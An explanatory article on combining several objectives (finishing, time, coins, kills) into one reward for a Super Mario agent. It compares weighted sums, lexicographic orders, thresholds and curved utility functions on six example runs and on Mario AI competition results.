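# Combining goal completion, time, coins and enemies defeated into one reward for a game agent

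## What a game agent is scored on, and why the scores alone do not rank its runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most of its methods use a single number as the reward, but games rarely provide one that covers everything a designer cares about. A run through a level of Super Mario Bros. can be measured by whether the agent reaches the flag, how much time is left, how many coins it collects and how many enemies it defeats. These quantities have no common unit, so anyone who wants to train an agent on all of them, or just to say which of two runs was better, has to decide how much more of one makes up for less of another.

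The difficulty is also common outside games. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want more power but also fewer irrigation shortfalls and less flood risk. According to the guide, the usual response is to assign a reward or penalty to each kind of event, add them up, train the agent, watch what it does, and change the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. A platform game is convenient for studying this procedure because it has few objectives, a program can measure them exactly, and a bad choice of numbers harms nobody.

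### Rewards, returns and policies

At each step, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action; the environment then returns a new state and a reward. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) describes a Mario agent whose state is a stack of four consecutive screen images (a single image does not show which way anything is moving). The agent had seven actions: do nothing, go left, jump on the spot, and go right while pressing jump, run, both or neither. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward.

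More reward over the whole run, that is, since a step that pays nothing now may lead to a coin later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) uses 0.99 in its Mario experiments. At 0.99, a reward of 100 adds about 37 to the return if it arrives after 100 steps, and about 13 if it arrives after 200. The same policy can produce different runs by chance, so researchers compare policies by expected return, the average return over the runs that a policy would produce.

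In the multi-objective version of the problem, the reward is a vector with one number for each objective. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues) describes this as the only difference between the two formal models. The return is also a vector, because the sum above is computed separately for each objective, and a policy's value is a vector of expected returns.

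Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on being able to order any two policies, which is possible because each policy's value is a single number. When the value is a list, one policy may have a higher expected coin count and another a faster expected finish. Teoh and colleagues note that the values then give only a partial ordering of the policies.

One reason to keep the list of separate scores is that you can't tell from a total how much each score contributed. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. With only one overall value, the robot can report that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451 units, but its owner learns very little from this. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute the estimate or the importance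 someone assigned to the dog.

Many tasks that appear to have one objective began with several. Teoh and colleagues point to Hopper, a standard test in which a one-legged simulated robot learns to hop. Its reward is 1.5 times forward speed, plus 0.001 times a term for control effort, plus a bonus for staying upright. Somebody chose those coefficients, and an agent trained on this reward receives only the total. The ordinary Mario environment also adds several terms together. *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the PyPI page for the Python package that runs the game, defines the reward for a step as the change in Mario's horizontal position, plus a penalty for time on the clock, plus −15 if Mario dies, with the total clipped to the range from −15 to 15. Coins and defeated enemies add nothing to this reward. Leaving them out is a choice too, and a defensible one if the agent only has to move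 right quickly without dying, which is how the package describes the aim of the game.

### The five rewards of the Mario environment

MO-Gymnasium is an open-source library of more than 20 test environments that return reward vectors. Felten and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, and the Farama Foundation maintains it along with other open-source reinforcement-learning software. Its Mario environment is the first level of the game and follows the five objectives of Yang and colleagues. Farama Foundation's *Available environments* warns that support for the Mario environment is limited, but its rewards are simple enough to set out in full. The definitions below come from the appendix by Felten and colleagues, and the bounds come from Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario*.

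| Component | Reward after one step | Lowest and highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Increase in Mario's horizontal position | No limit either way |
| Time | Minus the time that has passed | No lower limit; 0 |
| Death | −25 if Mario died, otherwise 0 | −25; 0 |
| Coins | +100 for a coin | 0; 100 |
| Enemies | Points that the game awards for a kill | 0; no upper limit |

The table includes no reward for finishing the level, and touching the flag ends the episode. A policy trained on these rewards may well finish anyway, because the distance component rewards progress towards the flag at the right-hand end of the level. But an agent one step from the flag gains only that last bit of distance by taking the step, and if coins or enemies remain within reach, it has a reason to turn back for them.

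The sizes of the numbers matter just as much. Suppose a designer scores each step with a weighted sum, which multiplies every component by a fixed weight and adds the results, with all five weights set to 1. A coin then adds 100 to the score and a death subtracts 25, so one coin offsets four deaths. This ratio is the exchange rate between the two objectives, meaning the amount of one that the rule treats as worth one unit of the other. Shrinking all five weights to 0.2, so that they sum to one, does not change this rate. Equal weights give the components equal importance only if their units are already equally important, and nothing about a coin or a death makes 100 and −25 such units.

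No agent can make that four-for-one trade literally, because the episode ends when Mario dies and a run therefore contains at most one death penalty. (In the original version by Yang and colleagues, Mario had up to three lives per episode.) The exchange rate still shapes what the agent learns. A jump that is certain to win a coin and kill Mario adds a net 75 to the reward from those two components. The main loss is the reward from the rest of the level, since a dead Mario covers no more ground and collects no more coins. That loss is large early in the level but close to nothing near the end, where little is left to collect, so there the jump would increase the agent's total reward.

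Someone also had to choose the five components before anyone could weight them. Teoh and colleagues built a Mario environment with only three: forward movement, coins and the game's own score, which rises when Mario stomps on enemies but also when he breaks bricks. An agent trained there could get a high score mostly by breaking bricks, even if it defeated few enemies.

### What a step pays and what a run achieves

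The five numbers above form a reward vector, which the environment returns after every step and the agent learns from. If Mario moves three units to the right and picks up a coin while the clock advances by one, the vector might be (3, −1, 0, 100, 0). A designer reviewing a finished run usually wants to know instead whether Mario reached the flag, how much time he had left, and how many coins and kills he got. These measurements, taken once over the whole run, form the performance vector.

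The performance vector differs from the sum of the reward vectors. The two nearly match for coins, since dividing the total coin reward by 100 gives the number of coins. Discounting breaks this match, because a discounted return gives more weight to an early coin than to a late one, while the count at the end of the run is the same whenever Mario picked them up. Time enters the reward vector as a running penalty and the performance vector as the time left on the clock. Finishing is the first entry of the performance vector and has no counterpart in the reward vector.

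To record the performance vector, the designer has to add a kill counter, because the game package on PyPI doesn't include one. After each step, the package reports the reward along with other values, including whether Mario has reached the flag, the time left, the coins collected so far and the score. The last step of a run therefore provides three of the vector's four entries. The score is a poor substitute for a kill count because it also includes points earned in other ways.

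### Six runs and what dominance settles

The running example is a set of six invented runs. Each is a performance vector (finished, time left, coins, kills), where finished is 1 if Mario reached the flag and 0 if he did not. We assume that all six runs cover the same distance, so distance cannot distinguish them. Run D, for example, could have run out of time at the foot of the flagpole.

| Run | Finished | Time left | Coins | Kills |
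|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 150 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 90 | 12 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 95 | 45 |
| E | 1 | 55 | 30 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 95 | 20 | 4 |

A is a speed run that ignores nearly everything on the way. B gathers coins, C fights, and F does a little of each at a fair pace. D has by far the most coins and kills but never finishes. Many designers would call D a failure, yet it would easily beat A under MO-Gymnasium's rewards with equal weights and no discounting. D's coins earn 9,500 against A's 500. A's 150-unit time advantage would narrow that gap by only 150 if the time penalty counts units of the game's clock, and a death penalty for D would narrow it by another 25. D's kills would widen it.

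Some comparisons need no weights. One run Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. (The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto.) In symbols, a run with vector $v$ dominates a run with vector $w$ when

$v_i \ge w_i$ for every objective $i$, and $v_i > w_i$ for at least one.

Felten and colleagues apply this test to the expected returns of policies, but it also works on the performance vectors of single runs. B dominates E because both finished and B has more time left (60 against 55), more coins (40 against 30) and more kills (6 against 5). If more of each quantity is better, a designer has no reason to prefer E, whatever they think a coin is worth. A designer who wanted Mario to avoid killing enemies would have to count kills as a cost, and B would then no longer dominate E.

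With that proviso, any monotonically increasing utility function ranks B above E. A utility function maps a vector to one number, and Felten and colleagues describe it as monotonically increasing if utility goes up whenever one objective improves and no other gets worse. A weighted sum meets this condition if all its weights are positive. If finishing had all the weight and the other three objectives had none, B and E would tie.

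Dominance removes only E. No run can dominate A, which has the most time left, or D, which has the most coins and kills. A run would need at least 40 coins to dominate B and at least 20 kills to dominate C. Only D meets either requirement, but D did not finish. Only A has more time left than F, so only A could dominate it, but A has 5 coins and F has 20. Dominance therefore does not rank any of the five remaining runs above another, and it ranks only one of the fifteen pairs among all six runs.

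That result is meagre because dominance ignores how much each objective matters. A run that leads by a single coin is not dominated by a rival that is far better at everything else. D did not finish the level, but it collected more coins than the four runs that did, so none of them dominates it. A lexicographic order compares runs on the most important objective first and uses the next only to break ties. It would put D last if finishing came first, but someone has to decide that finishing comes first, because the scores do not contain that information.

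Which runs are dominated also depends on which objectives are scored. If the designer removes time left, B dominates A and F as well as E, leaving only B, C and D. A and F looked like reasonable compromises, but they drop out because their advantage over B was in time left. Adding an objective can have the opposite effect. If damage counted and E were the only run in which Mario took none, B would no longer dominate E.

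Researchers call the set of options that nothing dominates the Pareto set. One approach is to compute the whole set and let a person choose from it, which is easy with five runs. Teoh and colleagues caution that for policies, the set can become too large to learn or search. Computing the set also only postpones the decision, because the person must still choose between A and B for some reason other than dominance.

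Coins and seconds are incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit of value. Two runs are incomparable only if neither is better and they are not equally good. Runs can therefore be comparable even without a common unit, and even when neither dominates the other. For example, a designer may be quite sure that A is better than D.

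## Choosing a rule that ranks the runs

A designer who is sure that A is better than D can use that judgement to test a ranking rule. The weighted sum fails the test because it puts D first. Of the other seven rules in the table, six put A above D and one leaves both runs off its list. But the best run still depends on which of those seven the designer uses.

| Rule | Order of the runs, best first |
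|---|---|
| Finishing, then time, then coins, then kills | A, F, C, B, E, D |
| Weighted sum with weights 1024, 8, 16 and 42 | D, C, B, A, F, E |
| Finishing, then time up to 90 units, then coins | F, C, A, B, E, D |
| Fastest finish with at least 20 coins | F, B, E (A, C and D do not qualify) |
| Sum of square roots | C, B, F, A, D, E |
| Product of the four numbers | C, B, E, F, A, D |
| Highest worst score | B and C tied, E, F, A, D |
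| Chebyshev distance, with weights chosen to favour F | F, C, A, B, E, D |

Every run except E, the dominated run, comes first or ties for first under at least one rule. The top-ranked run therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as on what the agent does in the level.

### Strict priority

A lexicographic order needs no weights, only a list of the objectives from most to least important. In symbols, with $\succ$ for "ranks above":

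$v \succ w$ if $v_i > w_i$ for the first $i$ at which $v_i \ne w_i$.

If the rule ranks runs by goal completion first and time left second, A wins with 150 time units left. Coins and kills don't affect the result, because no two finishers have the same time left. Objectives measured on a fine scale rarely produce ties, so the objectives ranked below them hardly ever count. If coins come second instead of time, B wins, and if kills do, C wins.

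Under this rule, no amount of a lower objective can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. Many designers would accept that for finishing, but it's much harder to accept for time, since a run with 151 time units left and no coins would beat a run with 150 left and 100 coins.

In return, the designer never has to say what a coin is worth. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes lexicographic ordering as the most common way to set priorities in motion planning, which computes paths for robots and vehicles. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example of a task with this structure. They argue that there is generally no straightforward way to write such a task as a single reward without sometimes giving the agent a reason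 to put a lower-priority law first.

A tolerance makes the order less strict. In the definition by Skalse and colleagues, the designer keeps every policy within a chosen margin of the best on the first objective, then every remaining policy within a margin of the best on the second, and so on. Suppose the designer applies this to the finished runs with a margin of 60 time units. A has the most time left, and C and F, with 90 and 95 units left, are close enough to stay in. F then wins because it has the most coins of the three.

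The margin has to be measured from the best run. Comparing runs two at a time and treating times within 60 units of each other as equal can produce a cycle in which no run is best. Under that rule, F beats A because their times are 55 units apart and F has more coins. B beats F for the same reason, with times 35 units apart. But A and B are 90 units apart, so A beats B on time.

### A constant exchange rate

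The formula for a weighted sum is

$u(v) = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$

The weights below come from the scoring of a competition for Mario-playing programs: 1024 for finishing, 8 per unit of time left, 16 per coin and 42 per kill.

| Run | Finishing | Time | Coins | Kills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1024 | 1200 | 80 | 84 | 2388 |
| B | 1024 | 480 | 640 | 252 | 2396 |
| C | 1024 | 720 | 192 | 840 | 2776 |
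| D | 0 | 0 | 1520 | 1890 | 3410 |
| E | 1024 | 440 | 480 | 210 | 2154 |
| F | 1024 | 760 | 320 | 168 | 2272 |

Run D, which didn't finish, beats the runner-up, C, by 634 points. These weights make finishing worth 64 coins or about 24 kills, and D has 83 more coins and 25 more kills than C. This is easy to miss from the weights alone, because the finishing weight of 1024 is so much larger than the coin weight of 16. With the other weights unchanged, D ranks first until the finishing weight passes 1658, and ranks last only once it passes 2280.

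The order of A and B is even more sensitive to the weights. With 16 points per coin, B leads by 2396 to 2388. With 15, A leads by 2383 to 2356. Few people could say whether a coin deserves 15 points or 16, so it is sensible to treat A and B as about equally good under these weights. If the designer strongly prefers one of them, the weights are wrong.

A weighted sum assumes that the trade-off between two objectives is the same everywhere. Here a coin is worth two time units whether Mario has 5 coins or 95. Hayes and colleagues note that this assumption usually holds when the objectives are amounts of goods to buy or sell on an open market, where the weights are the goods' prices. Mario's coins and seconds have no market prices, so the designer has to choose the weights. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning* also warns that good weights depend heavily on the scenario, that people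 misread them, and that the objectives often need rescaling first. In Mario, a level with three times as many coins would triple the reward available from coins, even though the designer's priorities had not changed.

Weighted sums remain common largely because they are convenient. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) explains that a weighted sum keeps rewards additive, so a designer can combine the rewards at each step and train with standard algorithms.

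### The run that no weights select

No run dominates F, yet no set of positive weights makes it the winner.

F cannot beat both A and B at any fixed exchange rate between coins and time. F has 15 more coins than A but 55 fewer time units, so it beats A only if a coin is worth more than 55/15, or about 3.67, time units. F has 35 more time units than B but 20 fewer coins, so it beats B only if a coin is worth less than 35/20, or 1.75, time units.

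Counting kills doesn't help. Averaging A and B gives a finished run with 105 time units, 22.5 coins and 4 kills, while F has 95, 20 and 4. The average is at least as good as F on every measure, so its total is higher under any positive weights. That total is halfway between the totals of A and B, so at least one of them must outscore F.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give a smaller example. A robot taxi with three time steps left can complete three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. The scores are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the taxi serve both neighbourhoods, because one of the other two plans always has a higher total.

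On a graph of time against coins, F lies below the straight line from A to B. A Pareto set with such a dent is called non-convex, or concave, there. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, the dent covers nearly the whole set. A submarine loses 1 point for every step and can collect one of ten treasures, which are worth more the deeper they lie. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original values as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The best treasures are worth so much more than the rest that a weighted sum is always highest for either the nearest or the farthest. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports that all ten are undominated, but one of the two older methods tested there found only the two extremes.

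The problem can disappear when the designer judges policies by their averages. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the set of achievable expected returns has no dents if the agent may randomise its actions, so for every Pareto-optimal policy there are weights that can reach it. An agent that produced A half the time and B the other half would have better averages than F. But the weights that favour this mixture give A alone and B alone the same total, so training could return any of the three. Even the mixture would only produce runs like A or B, which wouldn't suit a designer who wants every run to be balanced like F.

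### Large weights in place of priorities

Run D beat the runs that finished because the finishing weight of 1024 was too small. A large enough weight gives finishing strict priority, and the designer can calculate how large it must be if the other objectives have upper limits.

Suppose no run can have more than 200 time units, 100 coins or 50 kills. An unfinished run can then earn at most

$8 \times 200 + 16 \times 100 + 42 \times 50 = 5300$.

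With a finishing weight above 5300, any run that finishes scores higher than every unfinished run, even if it gets no other reward. The other three weights then rank the finishers, and the order becomes C, B, A, F, E, D.

Weights can imitate a full lexicographic order in the same way. With whole-number scores and the same limits, a kill gets a weight of 1. A coin must outweigh 50 kills, so it gets 51. A time unit must outweigh 100 coins and 50 kills, worth 5150 together, so it gets 5151. Finishing must outweigh the largest possible total from all three, so it gets 1,035,351. If the clock recorded hundredths of a unit, the last two weights would be about a hundred times larger, because the smallest difference in time would still have to outweigh every coin and kill.

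This trick has long been used in optimisation. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) applies it to linear programs, problems in which all objectives and constraints are linear. Each objective's weight is a power of some number $N$, with higher powers for higher priorities. The paper proves how large $N$ must be for the weighted sum to have the same best solutions as the lexicographic order. The scores need not be whole numbers, but the proof covers only the best solutions, so the weighted sum may rank the others differently.

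Very large weights can also disrupt learning. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained game agents at Ubisoft with a method that raises the weight on a requirement while the agent violates it. As a test, they required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The weight kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed, and performance did not recover when they replaced the requirement with a feasible one. Capping the weights prevented the collapse.

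### Thresholds and constraints

Often a designer wants enough of something, and more than enough has no further value. A threshold $\tau_i$ expresses this by replacing the score $v_i$ with

$\min(v_i, \tau_i)$.

Tercan and Prabhu combine thresholds with a lexicographic order. Every objective except the last gets a threshold, and scores beyond it count as equal. If finishing comes first, time second with a threshold of 90, and coins third, then A, C and F tie on time and F wins with 20 coins. F wins with any time threshold above 60 and up to 95. At 60 or below B wins, and above 95 A does. F's win is therefore much less sensitive to the exact number chosen than B's narrow lead over A under the weighted sum. The drawback is that narrowly missing the time threshold outweighs any number of coins. With the threshold at 90, a run with 89 time units and 100 coins would rank below C.

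A threshold is fixed, whereas a tolerance depends on the best run available. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with two travellers, one who wants to arrive within 30 minutes and another who will accept a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. If a new Mario run finished with 200 time units left, a threshold of 90 would still leave F ahead of A, but a tolerance of 60 would now exclude every run with less than 140 units left, including F.

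A constraint is stricter than a threshold. It removes every run that misses a required level and ranks the others by a single measure:

maximise $f(v)$ among runs with $v_k \ge d_k$ for every constraint $k$.

Speedrunning, the hobby of completing video games as fast as possible, ranks runs by time within separate categories. The "any%" category only requires a player to reach the end of the game, while "100%" requires full completion, which may mean collecting every item. Because each category has its own list, nobody has to decide how many seconds an item is worth. In Super Mario Bros., any% players use hidden warp zones to play only 8 of the 32 levels, and the record is 4 minutes 54.299 seconds. The "warpless" category requires all 32 levels, and its record is 18 minutes 49.972 seconds. The slower record is no worse an achievement, and the same player holds both.

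An any% category would rank the six runs A, F, C, B, E and leave out D. A category for finishers with at least 20 coins would rank them F, B, E. One that required 100 coins would be empty, which shows a weakness of this approach, since the designer has to know what is achievable before setting the threshold. Skalse and colleagues count not needing this knowledge as an advantage of lexicographic methods.

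Constraints also leave failed runs unranked. Under the any% rule, D ranks no higher than a run in which Mario dies at the first enemy. This is acceptable for a leaderboard, but an untrained agent fails nearly every time and needs a higher reward for failures that came closer to success. Training methods therefore usually turn constraints back into weights and adjust them automatically, as Roy and colleagues did.

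Their experiments compared this with choosing the weights by hand. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, and only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did well at reaching the goal. With a third requirement, about running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did. Stating the required percentages directly worked when the team imposed constraints one at a time. With five at once, the agent obeyed all of them but no longer reached the goal. It did both after the team added a constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. For Mario, this means making finishing the level a constraint too, instead of relying on the main reward for it.

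Agents have been harder to train with thresholds inside a lexicographic order. Tercan and Prabhu found that the usual algorithm for this rule fails on a common kind of task, in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route taken. Mario is such a task when finishing the level is the first objective. Their alternative, which adjusts the policy directly, did better on the cases where the usual algorithm failed.

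### Curved utility functions

The remaining rules let the exchange rate change with the amounts. The mildest passes each score through a function $g$ that flattens as the score rises, and then adds up the results:

$u(v) = w_1 g(v_1) + \dots + w_n g(v_n)$

If $g$ is the square root, the first coin adds 1 to the total and the hundredth adds about 0.05. This suits a designer who wants some of everything and values each extra coin less. With all weights at 1, C ranks first with 18.4, followed by B with 17.5, F with 17.2 and A with 16.9. D falls to fifth, partly because its 95 coins now count only about four times as much as A's 5. But D still ranks above E, which finished. Finishing is either 0 or 1, so the square root leaves it unchanged, and it still needs a large weight or a separate priority.

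*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rules of this shape can express fairness or caution about risk, but make it harder to estimate which change to the policy would raise the score, so earlier methods needed many more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper proves that the number of samples its new method needs grows with the required accuracy at about the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

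A product rewards balance more strongly:

$u(v) = (v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n)^{1/n}$

Economists call this Nash welfare. Taking the root doesn't change the order, so the runs can be ranked by their products: C has 21,600, B 14,400, E 8,250, F 7,600, A 1,500 and D 0. In Peng and colleagues' taxi example, the plan with one ride in each neighbourhood has the highest product.

Under a product, equal percentage gains are worth the same. One more coin raises A's coin total by 20%, which is worth 30 more time units. For B, one more coin is a gain of only 2.5%, which is worth 1.5 time units. The designer doesn't have to choose units either, since counting each coin as 100 points multiplies every product by 100 without changing their order.

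The main problem with multiplying scores is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. A run that finished quickly with 40 coins but defeated no enemies would score 0, the same as run D. Adding 1 to every score before multiplying avoids this, but then the choice of units affects the order again. Negative scores, such as MO-Gymnasium's time penalties, don't work in a product.

A designer who cares most about an agent's weakest point can rank runs by their lowest score. The objectives then need a common scale, because otherwise the 1 for finishing would be the lowest number in every finished run and all five finishers would tie. Dividing by the largest possible amounts, $m_i$, gives

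$u(v) = \min_i \, (v_i / m_i)$.

With limits of 200, 100 and 50, B and C tie at 0.12, followed by E at 0.10, F at 0.08, A at 0.04 and D at 0. A's score comes from its 2 kills out of 50, so its speed has no effect. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, warns that this rule can make policies too conservative, and describes a softer version that averages the scores but gives the lowest ones the most weight.

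The Chebyshev rule measures how far a run falls short of a target. The target $z$ is at least as good as the best possible result on each objective, and the run with the smallest value of

$\max_i \, w_i \, |z_i - v_i|$

wins. If the target is (1, 200, 100, 50) and the weights again divide each shortfall by the largest possible amount, this gives exactly the same order as the lowest score. Other weights can make F win. F falls short of the target by 105 time units, 80 coins and 46 kills. If the designer divides every run's shortfalls by those numbers and gives finishing a weight of 1, F's largest shortfall is 1. Every other run does worse than F on something, since none dominates it, so its largest shortfall is above 1: 1.10 for C, 1.19 for A and 1.33 for B.

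The same construction works for any undominated run. *Multi-condition multi-objective optimization using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) states more generally that the Chebyshev rule can reach every Pareto-optimal solution. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three undominated policies. A weighted sum could find only two and missed the one with the highest value, while a Chebyshev rule with a lexicographic tie-break found all three. The tie-break helps because two runs with the same largest shortfall otherwise tie even if one is better on everything else.

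The Chebyshev rule is less reliable in training than this suggests. The designer needs a target before knowing what the agent can achieve, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026) estimates the target and updates it during training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) reports that fixed Chebyshev rules often make deep reinforcement learning unstable. Its method switches to a smoother approximation whenever the objectives pull the policy in opposite directions. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested weighted sums and Chebyshev rules on two small problems, including Deep Sea Treasure. With both kinds of rule, the agents often lost good solutions they had already found. Training may therefore fail to produce F even when some weights are guaranteed to select it.

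### A procedure for choosing

The choice of rule doesn't always matter. Williams trained language models on separate scores for qualities such as factuality and toxicity, combined the scores with seven different rules, and found that the differences between the resulting models were indistinguishable from noise. This may be partly because some of the scores were fairly strongly correlated, and most rules produce similar rankings when scores rise and fall together. By contrast, collecting more coins tends to leave less time, because fetching them takes Mario time.

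Hayes and colleagues recommend starting from what is known about the user's wishes and then choosing an algorithm.

1. Collect a dozen or so runs that the agent might produce, including lopsided ones like D. Ask the designer to compare pairs of them, and record only the judgements the designer is sure about.
2. For each objective, ask whether any amount of the others could make up for missing it. If the answer is no, as it often is for finishing, put that objective first or make it a constraint.
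3. For each remaining objective, ask whether some amount is enough. If so, set a threshold there.
4. Ask how many time units a coin is worth in a run with few coins, and again in a run with many. If the answers are close, use a weighted sum. If the value falls as coins pile up, use square roots or a product. A designer who mainly wants to avoid a weak spot should use the lowest score or a Chebyshev rule.
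5. Rank the collected runs and compare the result with the recorded judgements. Then change each weight and threshold by about a tenth. If the winner changes, ask the designer about the runs that swapped places before training anything.

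## How two scoring rules rank the same Mario competition results

The weights of 1024, 8, 16 and 42 that put run D first come from the Mario AI competition, which ran from 2009 to 2012. Entrants wrote programs to play Infinite Mario Bros., an open-source clone of Super Mario Bros. that generates its own levels. The organisers first ranked the programs by distance, with a list of tie-breakers, and later added a weighted score. Applied to the figures they published for September 2009, the two rules give different winners.

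### Distance, then tie-breakers

*marioai*, Togelius and Karakovskiy's project page for the competition's software, lists two events in 2009, in London on 24 August and in Milan on 7 September. *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*, by Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, reports that a program's score depended only on how far it got towards the goal on 40 generated levels. Distance works well when many entrants are weak, because a program that dies halfway through a level beats one that dies at the start. But programs that reach the end of every level get the same score.

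The organisers broke ties lexicographically, first by time left on the game's clock, then by kills, then by Mario's condition (Karakovskiy and Togelius, 2012, *The Mario AI Benchmark and Competitions*). These tie-breakers decided the result in Milan, where two programs cleared all 40 levels.

| Entrant | Levels cleared | Distance | Time left | Kills | Mode (Mario's condition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
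| Baumgarten | 40 | 46,564.8 | 4878 | 373 | 76 |
| Lawford | 40 | 46,564.8 | 4841 | 421 | 69 |

Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London won because the scoring rule compared time left before kills. His program finished with 37 more time units than Lawford's over 40 levels, or less than one unit per level. Lawford's program killed 48 more enemies, about 13% more, but under this rule no lead in kills could outweigh the difference in time. Lawford would have won if the organisers had compared kills before time left.

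They later did. Claessens (2012), in *Mario AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Maastricht University, lists the rules for 2012 as distance first, then a weighted score, then kills, coins, time left and computing time. (Claessens also writes that computing time settled the 2009 tie, but the organisers' own account gives time left in the game.)

Computing time is hard to include in a score. Karakovskiy and Togelius remark that dividing the score by computing time would make a trivial agent the winner. An agent that always runs right needs almost no computation, so it could score a tenth as much as a good program in a hundredth of the time, which would make its ratio ten times as high. Claessens reports that the organisers instead disqualified any program that averaged more than 40 milliseconds per step.

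### Harder levels and a points system

After Milan, distance no longer separated the best programs, and Togelius and colleagues write that they had to make the competition harder to tell the top entrants apart. Baumgarten's program used A*, a standard method that searches through possible moves for the shortest route to a goal. For 2010 the organisers added dead ends, where a program that takes the wrong path has to turn back. The dead ends multiplied the routes to search, and programs that relied on search alone ran out of time. None of the nine programs entered that year cleared every level.

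The organisers also added a learning track. *Call for participation* (Togelius, 2010) described its aim as learning to play one particular level optimally. Each program could play the level 10,000 times, and only the next attempt counted. Distance alone would be a poor measure here, since a program with that much practice may well finish the level, and distance doesn't measure how well it does so.

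The software already had a points system by then. Karakovskiy's *Class MarioSystemOfValues* (2010) documents adjustable weights dated 27 March 2010, but it is less clear which events used them. A course wiki at TU Berlin describes three tie-breaking categories for programs that cleared every level in 2010, which suggests that the main track still worked as before. But the winner of the 2010 learning track averaged about 9,003 points per level, more than twice the 4,096 that Claessens gives as the maximum a program can earn from distance. Togelius and colleagues admit there was confusion about which software version and settings each event used.

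*Learning Levels of Mario AI Using Genetic Algorithms* (Baldominos, Saez and colleagues, 2015) gives the championship score in full, as a weighted sum of the following items.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 1 per unit |
| Finishing the level | 1024 |
| Mario's final condition (0 small, 1 big, 2 able to throw fireballs) | 32 per step |
| Time left | 8 per unit |
| Coins | 16 each |
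| Enemies killed | 42 each |
| Extra for killing by jumping on the enemy | 12 each |
| Extra for killing with a thrown shell | 17 each |
| Extra for killing with a fireball | 4 each |
| Fire flowers eaten | 64 each |
| Mushrooms eaten, ordinary or green | 58 each |
| Hidden blocks found | 24 each |

Claessens gives the same weights. Finishing a level is worth as much as 128 time units, or the 64 coins or roughly 24 kills in the earlier example. A kill is worth slightly more than five time units. Kills by jumping or by shell earn extra points, so 19 by jumping or 18 by shell outweigh finishing a level.

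Getting through the level is worth more than the 1024-point finishing bonus, because distance also earns points. Covering a whole level can earn 4096 points, four times the bonus. Run D ranked first in the earlier example partly because all six runs had covered the same distance. A program that collected coins near the start and then died would miss most of those 4096 points as well as the bonus.

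Some items also add to the score through more than one line of the table. Claessens points out that a mushroom earns 58 points when Mario is already big but 90 when he is small, because it then also improves his condition by one step. The mushroom also makes him more likely to survive, which its weight does not include.

### Points for dying early

The time term is flawed. Claessens tested a program on 100 levels at each of three difficulties, with five attempts per level. On the hardest setting, the program never finished a level and covered an average of 46.2 of the 256 cells, but it still averaged 2,379 points.

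Most of those points came from the clock. The program died with an average of 167.8 time units left, worth 1,342 points, while the distance it covered was worth about 739. It collected under 4% of the coins and killed under 4% of the enemies, too few to account for the rest of the score without the clock. So failed runs earned points for time left. A level starts with 200 time units, and a program that dies almost at once keeps nearly 1,600 points, more than the bonus for finishing.

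This narrows the gap between a program that fails immediately and one that lasts a while before failing. Dying early still isn't a good strategy, because a program that finishes the level earns far more from distance. The 2009 rule avoided the problem by using time left only to break ties in distance. A weighted score could avoid it by awarding points for time only when Mario finishes.

Karakovskiy expected the weights to steer behaviour quite directly. According to the documentation, an agent would collect every coin before finishing if a coin were worth 1000 points and time nothing, and a very high value for kills would produce a perfect killer.

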